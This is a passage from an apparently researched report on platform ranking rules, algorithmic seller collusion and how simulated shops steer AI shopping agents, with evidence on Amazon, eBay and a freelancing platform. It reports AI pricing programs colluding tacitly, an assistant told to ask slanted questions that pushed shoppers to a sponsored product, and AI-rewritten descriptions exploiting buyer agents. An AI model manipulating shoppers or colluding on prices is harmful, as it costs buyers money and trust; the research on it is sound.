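### Showing only the cheapest sellers

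The simpler rule Johnson and colleagues study is price-directed prominence, in which the platform shows buyers only the k cheapest of n sellers and the others sell nothing. Buyers get lower prices but fewer products to choose from.

If the sellers are competing, the rule pushes the displayed prices down to cost. In the model, buyers then gain if

k ÷ n > e^(−m ÷ μ)

where m is the markup over cost without the rule, and μ measures how much buyers' tastes differ. Competing sellers in this model always charge a markup larger than μ, because buyers with strong tastes will pay extra for their favourite. The right-hand side is therefore always below e^(−1), or about 0.37. A platform can hide up to 63% of the products and still leave buyers better off. With ten sellers, showing four is certain to help buyers, while showing three is certain to hurt them.

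If the sellers collude fully and are patient enough to keep it up, the rule always hurts buyers. The cartel lowers its price a little, but not enough to make up for the lost choice. The price falls because a cartel with ten products on display keeps prices high partly so that its products don't take sales from one another, and this matters less when only three are visible.

The rule can make a cartel harder to hold together, because a seller that undercuts the others wins more of the market. But it can't break up a cartel of very patient sellers, and sellers that use fast pricing software are in effect very patient. If the software can respond to a price cut within a minute, a seller that undercuts gets extra sales for only a minute.

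### Letting the price-cutter keep its place

Suppose two sellers with no costs offer identical products, and one sale is available each day. If both charge $10, they split the market and each earns an average of $5 a day. If one cuts its price to $9, it takes the whole market and earns $9 that day. The next day the other starts a price war, and from then on neither earns anything.

Colluding is worth 5 + 5δ + 5δ² + …, which adds up to 5 ÷ (1 − δ). Cheating is worth 9. Collusion therefore holds when

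5 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 9, or δ ≥ 4/9

A seller has to value tomorrow's dollar at only 45 cents to stay in the cartel. (Undercutting by a cent instead of a dollar would raise this to about 50 cents.)

If the seller that cut its price kept the whole market, it would earn $9 every day instead of $5, so it would cheat no matter how patient it was. The second rule, dynamic price-directed prominence, builds on this idea. The platform shows only one seller, starting with the cheapest. That seller keeps its place as long as it doesn't raise its price and no rival undercuts it by more than a fixed amount. Otherwise, the place goes to whichever seller is cheapest that day.

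To be sure of keeping the place at $9, the seller needs a cushion of $9, since a retaliating rival could charge nothing. But a much smaller cushion is enough to break the cartel. With a cushion of $5, the seller can charge $9 on the first day and $5 from then on. Even a rival that charges nothing then undercuts it by only $5, which does not exceed the cushion, so the seller keeps the place. By cheating, the seller earns $9 on the first day and $5 every day after, which is more than earning $5 a day from the start.

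| Cushion | What the cheat can be sure of earning each day after the first | Lowest discount factor at which collusion holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0.44 |
| $2 | $2 | 0.57 |
| $4 | $4 | 0.80 |
| $5 | $5 | Collusion never holds |

Either seller could cheat in this way, so with a $5 cushion a cartel would have to promise each of them more than $5 a day on average. The cartel can't do that, because the market is worth only $10 a day. The same reasoning rules out collusion at any lower price above cost, and in theory the sellers compete for the place until the price reaches cost.

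The rule also makes it harder for sellers to share the market. If both charge $10, the platform picks one and keeps showing it, so the other earns nothing. The favoured seller could hand over its place by raising its price for a day, but it would then have to trust its rival to hand the place back.

### What the programs did

Johnson and colleagues tested both rules on their Q-learning programs, mostly with two sellers. Some simulated buyers saw only the seller that the rule favoured, and the rest saw both. The table compares each outcome with no steering. The last two rows show how often buyers gained across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration.

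| | Buyers' tastes differ more | Buyers' tastes differ less |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: price | −7% | −8% |
| Simple rule: consumer surplus | −7% | +35% |
| Dynamic rule: price | −18% | −15% |
| Dynamic rule: consumer surplus | +25% | +75% |
| Simple rule: settings in which buyers gained | 13% | 83% |
| Dynamic rule: settings in which buyers gained | 68% | 80% |

The results reported for the dynamic rule are its best, from simulations in which 96% or 99% of buyers saw only the favoured seller. When all buyers saw only that seller, much of the gain disappeared. A hidden seller then earned nothing over a wide range of prices, so its program could not learn that a lower price was better. Making the cushion larger than necessary caused a similar problem. It raised prices again in the simulations, although in theory the extra size makes no difference.

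With three sellers and more varied tastes, the simple rule hurt buyers in every combination of settings, while the dynamic rule helped them in 98%. But the dynamic rule's gain in the main set-up was only 13%, so a platform that adopted it because of the 75% figure would probably be disappointed.

These percentages are from the 2020 working paper. The abstract of the *Econometrica* version, *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023), omits them but has the same message. Steering can benefit buyers, though this may require rules that consider past behaviour and treat sellers in a "nonneutral fashion".

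### Rules that the platform learns

Both of these rules often leave a buyer with a single seller. Brero and colleagues looked for rules that keep more sellers on display. In their design, the platform sets a price ceiling and shows every seller at or below it.

In theory, a price ceiling just above cost is nearly perfect, because every seller charges close to cost and buyers see them all. But if costs rise above the ceiling, sellers can't be shown without losing money, and the market shuts down. Brero and colleagues therefore let the ceiling depend on the prices that sellers post, and had the platform learn the best rule by trial and error. It fixed a rule, let two Q-learning sellers adapt to it, measured consumer surplus and then tried another.

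The learned rules beat both rules from Johnson and colleagues and brought consumer surplus close to its maximum. Committing to a rule seems to have mattered, because when the platform instead kept adjusting its rule while the sellers were still learning, it did no better than the dynamic rule.

The first learned rules failed when Brero and colleagues raised the sellers' costs. Training the platform against occasional random prices made the flexible ceiling much more robust. A ceiling that ignored posted prices still left buyers with nothing.

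Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, made the task harder by hiding the sellers' costs, which were either 1.0 or 1.5, from the platform. Learned rules raised consumer surplus by 8.4% on average over the best fixed ceiling. But a rule written by hand did better than the learned average:

- Show every seller that charges no more than the lowest price on offer.
- If the lowest price is below 1.31, treat it as 1.31, so that sellers aren't forced to undercut one another any further.
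- Never show a seller that charges more than 1.55.

This handwritten rule scored 0.736, compared with 0.697 for the average learned rule and 0.643 for the fixed ceiling. The best learned rules reached 0.755, but five of the 25 training runs scored below the fixed ceiling. A platform that chose the handwritten rule would give up little, and it could publish the rule in three sentences that people can read.

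### Whether the rule has to be secret

None of these results depends on secrecy. In both the theory and the simulations, the platform commits to a rule first, and the sellers then adapt to it. In the theory, the sellers know the rule, and prices fall because they respond to it. In the simulations, the Q-learning programs are not given the rule, but they learn its effects through their profits.

Secrecy could even protect the cartel. Suppose the platform secretly adopts the dynamic rule with a $5 cushion. A seller that doesn't know this expects a price cut to bring it $9 and then a price war, so it stays at $10 and never discovers the reward. A Q-learning program would eventually cut its price by accident, but an AI agent that concludes that price cuts start price wars might never try cutting its price.

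Johnson and colleagues suggest that a platform should tell sellers when it uses the dynamic rule. Their ordinary programs stored only the last prices, not which seller held the favoured place. When the programs could also track this, the best gain for buyers rose from 25% to 50% in the case where buyers had more varied tastes. The researchers changed what data the programs had and didn't test an announcement, but a seller's designer would have to know about the favoured place to make a program track it.

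Publishing a rule could help colluders plan around it. A published ceiling, for example, might become the price they agree on. Under the fixed ceiling of 1.55, sellers with low costs did charge exactly 1.55, which is above the competitive price of 1.47, but nobody had told them the ceiling, so hiding it didn't help. Publishing a cushion that is too small would also let colluders see that they were safe. With a $2 cushion, two sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 could work out that neither would gain by cheating. The remedy is to enlarge the cushion rather than hide it, because a seller that doesn't know the cushion's size can't count on keeping its place.

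The dynamic rule applies to all firms at all times, whether or not they collude. Unlike the governance graph with its published penalties, it needs no collusion detector, so firms have no threshold to stay just below.

### Publishing the rule and publishing prices

Openness can help a cartel, mainly when it reveals what rivals are doing. A cartel has to notice when a member cheats, and petrol stations can do this because they display their prices on roadside signs.

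Suppose one of the two sellers charging $10 cuts its price to $9, and the other takes t days to notice. The cheat earns $9 a day for t days and then nothing. Collusion holds if

9 × (1 − δᵗ) ≤ 5, or δᵗ ≥ 4/9

With a discount factor of 0.95 a day, the cartel survives a delay of up to 15 days but not one of 16. Giving sellers a live feed of one another's prices cuts the delay to almost nothing, but a platform can publish its ranking rule without providing that feed.

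In practice, a platform can't hide listed prices from sellers if it shows them to buyers, because a seller's agent can pose as a buyer. It can more easily hide privately negotiated prices, winning bids and individual sales. The dynamic rule requires little of this information. A challenger needs to know the favoured seller's price, which every shopper can see.

Publishing prices doesn't always help sellers, however, because agents can use the information to undercut a low price as well as to match a high one. It drove prices down in the simulated labour market described earlier, where AI agents were competing for individual jobs and hadn't formed a cartel.

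Buyers can be worse off when platforms use information about demand to guide sellers' prices. RealPage, for example, collects rental data and recommends prices to landlords, and Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, cite evidence that using such data can raise rents. In a mathematical model of platforms that recommend prices, Hickok (2024), in *Algorithm Design Meets Information Design*, proves that revealing everything the platform knows about demand is the worst design for buyers, whether firms collude or compete.

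Hiding demand information may not help either. Wang and Ye simulated two Q-learning sellers in a market where demand was randomly high or low each round. A cartel member gains most from cheating when demand is high. Theory therefore predicts that moderately patient sellers collude more profitably if they can't tell when demand is high, while very patient sellers can resist the temptation and profit from knowing. The programs did the opposite, and the patient ones earned more when they didn't know demand. A regulator who followed the theory and hid demand from patient programs could have raised their profits.

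A platform can therefore decide separately whether to publish its ranking rule, its sellers' prices and its knowledge of demand. The evidence against publishing prices and demand knowledge is mixed, and it gives little reason to hide the rule.

### Whether a platform would keep to the rule

These models assume that the platform aims to help buyers, but a real platform also wants to earn fees. With a fixed number of shoppers, neither rule from Johnson and colleagues could raise sellers' total revenue in the simulations, so a platform that takes a share of revenue would lose money. It could recover the loss if lower prices attracted more shoppers. When shoppers' tastes differed less, the platform broke even under the dynamic rule if each 1% gain in consumer surplus brought in about 0.3% more shoppers. When tastes differed more, each 1% gain had to bring in 2% more shoppers, which is a lot to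 expect.

A fee per sale gives the platform a better reason to want low prices, because low prices usually mean more sales. A fee based on sellers' profits gives it a reason to want high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion on Online Marketplaces* describes a platform whose learning software chose which products to feature. When the platform charged a profit fee, the software learned on its own to punish sellers for undercutting, which helped them collude.

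*Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) found something similar in a simulation where the platform and the sellers both learned to exploit the biases of AI buyers. The sellers' tricks benefited buyers when the platform ranked by quality, but greatly harmed them when it ranked by sellers' bids.

A platform that steers in secret could start with a rule against collusion and switch to one that protects its fees. Sellers and buyers would see only that prices had risen.

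### Unequal treatment

The dynamic rule counters collusion by favouring one seller over others with equal offers. Suppose the favoured seller charges $5 and the cushion is $5. Shoppers won't see a new seller offering an identical product at $1, because it is only $4 cheaper. A shopper who believes the platform shows the cheapest offer would then pay five times the lowest price. In theory this shouldn't happen, because competition should already have pushed the price down to cost, but costs change and new sellers arrive.

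Johnson and colleagues offer a partial remedy in their *Supplement to "Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms"* (2023). The platform cancels the advantage at random times, tells the sellers, and gives the place to whoever is then cheapest. If resets are rare enough and the cushion is large enough, prices should in theory still fall to cost, because sellers compete fiercely for a place they expect to hold for a long time. Like the announced lotteries in the case for secret details, the resets are random, but their odds can be public.

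Showing several sellers at once would be fairer to newcomers and give buyers more choice. It would also give a cartel more ways to punish a member that cheats, because that member would share the page with rivals that can undercut it. The supplement proves that prices still fall to cost if there are enough sellers for each place on display. With the tastes and product quality of the main simulation, the proof needs almost 6,000 sellers for two places. The rule might work with far fewer, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

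Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that ranking by price alone may also let sellers win placement with cheap, poor products. A platform could compare prices only among products that meet a quality standard, but it would then have to measure quality in a way that sellers can't easily fake.

A platform with a legal duty to treat sellers neutrally might have trouble defending any rule that favours the first seller to cut its price. Its best defence would be that every seller could win the favoured position on the same terms, but that defence works only if the sellers knew the terms.

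## How far undisclosed ranking can steer AI buyers

A ranking can reward price cuts, or a platform's own products, only if buyers follow it. The 2025 prediction was that AI agents would mostly ignore the nudges that work on people, and that platforms would look for new ones. Experiments with AI agents in simulated shops support only part of this. Claims that stock is running out have little effect on agents, but their choices depend heavily on what the platform shows them first.

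### Nine simulated shops

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built working copies of nine kinds of online marketplace, including general retail, groceries, short-term lodging and freelance services. In each of 52 tasks, an agent had to buy a product that met fixed requirements, such as a laptop under $1,000, and was the best available on other features, such as weight or battery life. Each task had about 70 products on sale, and exactly one met all these criteria.

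Each task ran in two versions of the same shop, with the same products and prices. The control version had no steering, while the other used eight steering mechanisms to promote six randomly chosen products. None of the mechanisms involved a lie, and the agent could find every true price and feature before it paid.

Across five AI models, agents bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs but only 17.3% of steered ones. The share of runs in which they bought one of the six favoured products rose from 1.3% to 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was steered least, but its rate of buying the best product still fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Grok 4.3 bought a favoured product in 92% of its steered runs.

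These figures measure how far a platform can steer AI buyers, not how often platforms misuse that power. The six favoured products never included the best one, so the steering always worked against the buyer. A platform that promoted good products would do less harm, or none. Switching on all eight mechanisms at once also made the test severe, though Li and colleagues left out fake reviews, invented discounts and other deceptions that exist in real shops.

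### What ranking does by itself

Li and colleagues also tested each mechanism separately on 20 tasks in the general-retail shop. The agent was GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, which limits how much reasoning the model produces before it acts. Each row covers 60 runs.

| Mechanism | What the shop did | Runs in which the agent bought the best product |
|---|---|---|
| None | Showed results in a neutral order | 100% |
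| Sponsored placement | Put favoured products in labelled slots near the top | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Put favoured products first in results and recommendations | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | Revealed part of the price only on the product page | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselected extras or upgrades | 90.0% |
| Promotional framing | Added discount badges and reference prices | 93.3% |
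| Friction | Added steps to reach other products or undo a default | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | Added badges and made existing reviews more prominent | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and popularity | Pointed out low stock or high demand | 98.3% |
| All eight | | 51.7% |

The shop changed the order of its results without announcing it. This alone made the agent miss the best product in a quarter of the runs (a 75.0% success rate), even though the agent could have re-sorted or filtered the results.

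Sponsored placement did more damage, even though the shop labelled the slots. In a further test, Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot. Before the move, the agent opened the product's page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. Afterwards, it opened the page in all 60 and bought the product in 48. Prominence therefore changed how the agent judged the product, as well as whether the agent noticed it. The test didn't include the same slot without a label, so it can't show how much the label helped.

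### Two thousand products

A harder version of the test had 2,112 products on 88 pages. GPT-5.6 Sol, now at high reasoning effort, bought the best product in 90.0% of control runs and in none of the 50 runs with steering.

The best product was never on the first page, even in the control, where the agent must usually have found it by searching or filtering. In the steered shop, favoured products filled the first page. The agent stopped there every time and bought a product that met the fixed requirements but was not the best.

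Li and colleagues then gave the agent a decision procedure. Before browsing, the agent wrote down what the user had asked for. Before buying, it could call a checking tool, which required evidence that it had covered the available products and that no missing fact could change its choice. With this procedure, the agent bought the best product in 80.0% of steered runs, compared with 13.3% when it was only given written advice to do much the same things. It bought the best product in 66.7% of runs with the checking tool alone, and in 6.7% when it only wrote down the user's request. Each figure comes from only 15 runs.

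Advice had little effect on agents, which weakens the case for public rules. An agent could learn from a published ranking rule that the first page serves the seller or the platform and still not look past that page. Li and colleagues did not test giving agents the shop's actual ranking rule. How much a published rule helps buyers may depend on whether developers build agents that act on it.

### The cost of an honest label

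*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* separates the effect of a product's position from that of its labels by shuffling positions and randomly varying prices, ratings and labels. Three models from 2025 each picked one of eight products on a page with two rows of four.

All three models preferred products in the top row, but their column preferences differed. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to buy it. Position still mattered when the agents received a plain list of data instead of a page, and when the researchers told them to ignore position. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so a platform would have to keep retesting which positions increase sales.

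In any position, a "Sponsored" tag made a product less likely to sell, and an "Overall Pick" badge made it much more likely to sell. The table applies the estimated effects to a product that each model would choose 10% of the time if it were in the bottom row.

| After a move to the top row | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a "Sponsored" tag | 25% | 20% | 11% |
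| With no label | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| With an "Overall Pick" badge | 52% | 41% | 51% |

A platform that sells the top row would therefore sell 10% to 26% more of the promoted product if it left off the tag. Calling the paid product its "Overall Pick" would at least double sales compared with an honest tag. Voluntary disclosure puts platforms that disclose at a disadvantage to those that don't, which is a reason to make disclosure compulsory. The disadvantage would shrink if agents learned to suspect every top result, but that would hurt honest platforms too.

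A sponsored tag affects sales less than placement does. All three models still bought a sponsored product in the top row more often than an untagged one in the bottom row, and the newer agents in Li and colleagues' shops often bought from labelled slots.

For now, the assistants' published policies mostly go against this incentive. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed the policies as of May 2026. OpenAI said that it labelled ads in ChatGPT, kept them separate from answers and did not let them influence ChatGPT's recommendations. Anthropic said that Claude would carry no ads. Qiu and Mei warn that influence is harder to detect when it changes an answer's emphasis, or which options the assistant compares, than when it inserts a product.

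Sellers can also exploit agents' preferences. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, an AI model rewrote one product's description, which raised the product's market share by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. About a quarter of the rewrites made a clear difference, and the largest gain was 24 points. Only one seller in each market had this help, so the gains might disappear if every seller had it.

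### Nudges and their price

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, compared eight older models with people who had played the same game. Players chose between baskets of prizes and could spend points to see what was inside. People chose a particular basket 51% of the time, and 88% when the game offered it as the default. GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose the default almost every time. When the game suggested a basket at the start, people took it 37% of the time, while the models took it 62% to 99% of the time.

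Two of the models were less likely than people to accept a suggestion that came after they had already chosen, so not every nudge worked better on models. The models were still sensitive to nudges when asked to reason step by step.

The default was the basket with the most prizes, so choosing it usually led to a good score. GPT-4o Mini's average rose from 143 points to 180, slightly above the 175 that people scored with the same nudge. This supports one part of the case for undisclosed steering, which is that a buyer who easily follows nudges can do well if whoever designs them wants that outcome.

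*A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured the strength of nudges in money. An agent chose between two closely matched products, one with an extra sentence in its description. The researchers raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. The table shows how much more GPT-4o would pay for headphones when their description included the extra sentence.

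| Sentence | Extra price |
|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock." | 1.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | 12.9% |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | 19.8% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it", against a rival with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" | 22.3% |

On a $130 pair of headphones, the bestseller claim was worth about $17. The claims about keeping and returning state the same fact, so GPT-4o was paying 22.3% more for the wording alone. Susceptibility also varied by model, and the claim about audio experts was worth 14.0% to Llama 3.3 70B but only 1.6% to a Claude Sonnet model. Sellers would normally write such sentences, but a platform that rewrites product descriptions, as Shopify does, could choose them too.

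Buecheler and colleagues also measured how much being listed first, which only the platform controls, was worth relative to a product's price. It was worth at most 3.2% for highly price-sensitive models, 14.0% for GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% for two models that barely reacted to price.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* gives a much higher figure. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price. The studies differ in their tasks as well as their models and methods. Comparing two almost identical products is easier than weighing the many trade-offs among eight different ones. Position probably matters more when products are hard to compare or too numerous to inspect, which would also help explain the failures with 2,112 products.

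### Steering through a question

A platform that supplies the shopper's assistant can steer the shopper before it ranks any products. In a small synthetic test in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026), an AI assistant asked a simulated shopper one question about two products. The model behind the assistant then recommended a product in a separate session, where it was given the shopper's honest answer but was not told which product was sponsored.

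In one example, two pairs of headphones have equally good batteries. The sponsored pair is more comfortable, and the other is better on a third feature. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mainly about the third feature, and a little about comfort, truthfully answers "comfort". The recommender then picks the sponsored pair, although the other pair would suit this shopper much better.

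Over 40 cases, the recommender chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after a neutral question and 70% of the time after a question from an assistant, running on GPT-6 Sol, that was explicitly told to leave out the rival's strength. The slanted question left the shopper worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. When the assistant was told only that the platform would benefit from a sale of the sponsored product, its questions changed none of the recommendations.

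An AI judge that checked whether each recommendation fitted the shopper's answer approved all 20 it saw, including five that were clearly bad for the shopper. It detected the one-sidedness only when it assessed whether the question covered the important trade-off. All the cases used one template with invented preferences, so the test shows that this kind of steering can work but not how much it would matter in a real shop.

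### When the platform and the sellers both learn

The shops in these experiments did not adapt to their customers, but *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a platform and six sellers that learn by trial and error what earns them the most. The platform decides how far to rank products by sellers' bids instead of quality, and which product gets a badge. Sellers decide how much to bid and how heavily to polish their descriptions. The buyer is a mathematical formula, not an AI agent, and its biases are based on studies of AI models.

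| Who learns | Consumer surplus, compared with a market ranked by quality |
|---|---|
| Only the platform | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

When only the sellers learn, buyers gain because polishing a description costs nothing in the model and works best near the top of the page. A platform that ranks by quality puts the best sellers there, so they benefit most from polishing.

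The size of the losses depends heavily on how the formula weighs position against quality. First place adds 1.30 to a product's score, while the combined difference in quality and price between the best seller and the worst is only about 0.05. A product is therefore 3.7 times as likely to sell in first place as in fourth, but with equal placement the best product is only about 6% more likely to sell than the worst.

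A buyer like this barely judges products itself, and makes good choices mainly because the platform ranks good products highly. Its average surplus is 0.303 when the platform ranks by quality and 0.191 when the platform and sellers both learn. Under the model's equations, removing the buyer's biases would make it choose almost at random, with a surplus of about 0.14. The simulation is therefore evidence about buyers that rely on the ranking, and much weaker evidence about agents that compare products carefully.

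In the main version, the platform earns money only from bids. If it also takes a 10% commission on sales, the loss when both sides learn falls from 37.1% to 14.3%. Prices are fixed throughout, so a seller can't respond to a bad ranking by charging less.

The 27.0% result is not evidence that a platform would discover by itself how to exploit buyers. It comes from the version where only the platform learns, and sellers there never bid, so the platform earns nothing whatever it does and has no profits to learn from. The 37.1% result doesn't have this problem because the sellers do bid.

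### Whether better agents will solve the problem

Buyers with weaker biases would lose much less. In the same simulation, when both sides learn, reducing all the buyer's biases by 75% cut the loss to 10.9%, and reducing them by 90% cut it to 3.6%.

Real agents are also improving quickly. In Li and colleagues' general-retail shop, with all eight mechanisms on and reasoning effort set to low, GPT-5 from August 2025 never bought the best product. GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, in 51.7%. High reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol to 90.0%. GPT-5.5 improved less steadily, reaching 50.0% at medium effort and 48.3% at high. CAVEAT did not test any Claude, Gemini or GPT-6 model. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra may well resist steering better.

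However, the decision procedure made GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model than Sol, take 2.6 times as long in the general-retail shop. Cheaper models may be unable to follow the procedure at all. Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, bought the best product in only 4.2% of runs with the procedure, and in 22.9% after extra training. Shoppers with cheap agents could remain easy to steer long after the best agents can resist steering.

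Platforms can also make careful shopping harder. To see all 2,112 products, an agent would need 43 requests at Shopify's maximum of 50 results per request, or 212 at the 10 that UCP recommends. Filters would reduce the number if the platform offered the right ones and applied them honestly. A platform could also make a full search impractical by limiting requests, ostensibly to control traffic.

Better agents will probably be much harder to steer through order, labels and wording, but better reasoning cannot help an agent choose a product that the platform never returns or account for a preference that nobody asked about. In the selective-questioning test, a simple statistical formula was misled about as often as GPT-6 Sol because both lacked the same information. An agent has to search other shops to get around missing products, which a shopper's own agent can do but an agent supplied by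 the platform may not.

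## What platforms have done with undisclosed control

Researchers built the simulated shops to steer agents away from the best product. A company running a real marketplace chooses where to steer buyers, and sometimes it earns more by helping them. Most of the evidence on that choice comes from sites where people shop or hire. Some comes from advertising and share trading, where programs much simpler than today's AI agents have traded with each other for years.

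### How a marketplace earns from steering

*Monetizing Steering* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2023) analyses the incentive in a mathematical model of a marketplace with no competitors. The marketplace shows shoppers only one seller, which it either picks with an algorithm or selects by auctioning the place. It takes a percentage of each sale.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs each of them $12. At $20 nobody buys, and each dollar off the price brings in ten more buyers. The model then gives these results:

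| Fee | Who gets the place | Price | Sales | Marketplace earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Cheapest seller | $13.33 | 67 | $89 |
| 10% | Highest bidder | $16.67 | 33 | $156 |
| 25% | Cheapest seller | $16 | 40 | $160 |
| 25% | Highest bidder | $18 | 20 | $120 |
| None | Highest bidder | $16 | 40 | $160 |

With a 10% fee and a cheapest-first algorithm, the sellers undercut each other until they just cover their costs ($12 ÷ 0.9 = $13.33). If the marketplace auctions the place instead, the winner charges $16.67 because shoppers don't see its rival, but competition for the place forces it to bid away the profit. The marketplace earns 75% more and buyers pay 25% more.

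At a 25% fee, the marketplace prefers the cheapest seller because an auction winner would add its own markup on top of the fee and drive away too many buyers. Buyers are better off than they would be under an auction because, in this case, the marketplace's interests align with theirs.

Buyers still do badly, because the fee leads the cheapest seller to charge $16, which is what a single company would charge if it owned the marketplace and both sellers. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia point out that an audit of the algorithm would presumably raise no concerns, since it does promote the lowest price.

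In practice, a marketplace can't set the ideal fee for every product. In 2022 Amazon's Canadian site had 23 fee categories, with fees ranging from 6% to 45%, most often 15%. Where the standard fee is too low to capture the available profit, the marketplace can make up the difference by selling prominence. It can also sell its own products and choose a margin for each. That can lower prices by removing a markup, but it also gives the marketplace a reason to take sales from better products. The model is of little use for studying that danger, because its sellers mostly offer identical goods.

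### A redesign and a recommendation

eBay doesn't sell its own goods, and it earns more when more listings sell. In 2011 it changed its search so that shoppers first picked an exact product and then compared sellers' offers for it, with price counting heavily in the order. Dinerstein, Einav and colleagues (2018), in *Consumer Price Search and Platform Design in Internet Commerce*, studied the change using eBay's browsing records and a model of how shoppers search and sellers compete. A platform has to guide people to the product they want and also give sellers a reason to cut prices, and the two aims can conflict. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers estimated sellers' margins on identical goods at about 10% and found that showing shoppers fewer options could increase competition. A later randomised test by eBay showed that this is harder to do well when products differ in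 more than price.

This is evidence that a platform may use its control over ranking to make sellers compete. It is weak evidence for secrecy, because sellers could see the new page and work out that a lower price would rank them higher.

*Steering in Online Markets* (Barach, Golden and Horton, 2019) provides a closer test of private discretion. It reports two experiments on an online platform where firms hire freelancers. A model trained on the platform's records scored each applicant, but employers never saw the scores. For a random half of employers, the platform put a money-back badge on applicants who scored above 0.5, and on a few promising newcomers, without telling the freelancers. The first experiment covered 36,264 job openings in 2013 and 2014.

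Among the highest-scoring applicants, the badge raised the chance of being hired by about a fifth. It made no clear difference to the share of employers who hired someone, about 36% either way, or to how much employers spent. In the second experiment, a plain "recommended" label that came with no refund worked just as well. A recommended freelancer could ask for about 16% more and remain equally attractive to employers.

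The platform took a percentage of wages, so it could have gained by recommending expensive people. On average, however, its model gave a lower score to an applicant who asked for more. The badged freelancers charged more, but they had also completed about twice as many jobs, and Barach and colleagues found no sign that the badge led employers to hire more expensive people. Employers were no more satisfied with the results, however. Golden and Horton are former employees who own shares in the platform, which is a reason for some caution.

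The platform seems to have used its discretion honestly, with little measurable benefit to anyone except the freelancers it favoured. Employers in the experiment followed its recommendations even when it had no money at stake, so it could probably have sold them for some time before they lost their effect.

### Amazon's own brands

Shoppers can't always tell which products on Amazon are the company's own. According to The Markup's *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its Brands in Search Results* (2021), hundreds of Amazon's brands, such as Goodthreads and Happy Belly, carry labels that don't clearly identify them as Amazon's. Amazon also doesn't disclose how much weight its search ranking gives each factor.

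*Self-Preferencing at Amazon* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2023) tested whether that ranking favours Amazon by recording what 184 shoppers saw in 3,019 real searches, a total of 228,281 results. Amazon's brands appeared about six places higher than other products in the same search. Part of the gap arose because they tend to be cheap and well reviewed, but they still appeared about four places higher after adjusting for price, reviews, delivery and other visible features. That is more than half the advantage of sponsorship, which other sellers pay for and which was worth between six and seven places. Click and purchase rates, which Amazon can see but the researchers could not, might justify the higher placement.

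Two years later, in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay studied whether the practice harms shoppers. They used a browser extension to hide Amazon's brands from randomly chosen participants, who picked household goods knowing they might be sent one of their picks. Without Amazon's brands, people chose products with similar prices and ratings but fewer reviews, and they didn't search for longer.

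The researchers then fitted a model of demand to these choices:

| Change to Amazon's search results | Effect on consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Remove Amazon's brands | −5.5% |
| Remove the same number of products at random | −3.2% |
| Move Amazon's brands down four places | −0.33% |

Moving Amazon's brands down four places cancels the advantage found in the search results and leaves shoppers about one cent per search worse off. Some shoppers particularly like these brands and benefit from finding them quickly, and a ranking based on the average shopper would not account for that benefit.

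This is the best evidence that self-preferencing can be nearly harmless to buyers, but it covers only the short run. It leaves out companies that might never launch a product because they expect to rank below Amazon's, and it concerns goods that have plenty of substitutes, such as batteries and toilet paper. Fradkin took a job at Amazon after the team finished the work.

Amazon's treatment of its own brands then changed abruptly. Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from June 2023 to March 2024, collecting over 8 million results. In October 2023, the search ranking advantage of Amazon's brands shrank by about ten places on sites around the world, while other major brands stayed where they were. About three quarters of the change came from Amazon's choice of which products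 to include in the first three pages of results, and the rest came from moving products that remained on those pages.

The month before, the EU had designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", which bans it from self-preferencing, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had sued it. In March 2024 Amazon stated that its ranking models "do not differentiate" between its own products and other sellers', which may have been true at the time. The timing of the change suggests that Amazon favored its own brands until regulators acted, though it might instead have begun ranking them lower than a neutral ranking would, to avoid trouble with regulators. Waldfogel could measure the change but not what a neutral ranking would have been.

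However, *Recommender Systems and Competitive Harm* (Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay, 2025) describes a study by Jürgensmeier and Skiera that found little evidence of systematic self-preferencing by Amazon. The study counted a product's exposure everywhere on Amazon's site, including the recommendation carousels, in three countries. Together, these studies make it likely that Amazon favoured its own brands in search before October 2023, and much less likely that shoppers lost a lot in the short run.

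### Google's advertising exchange

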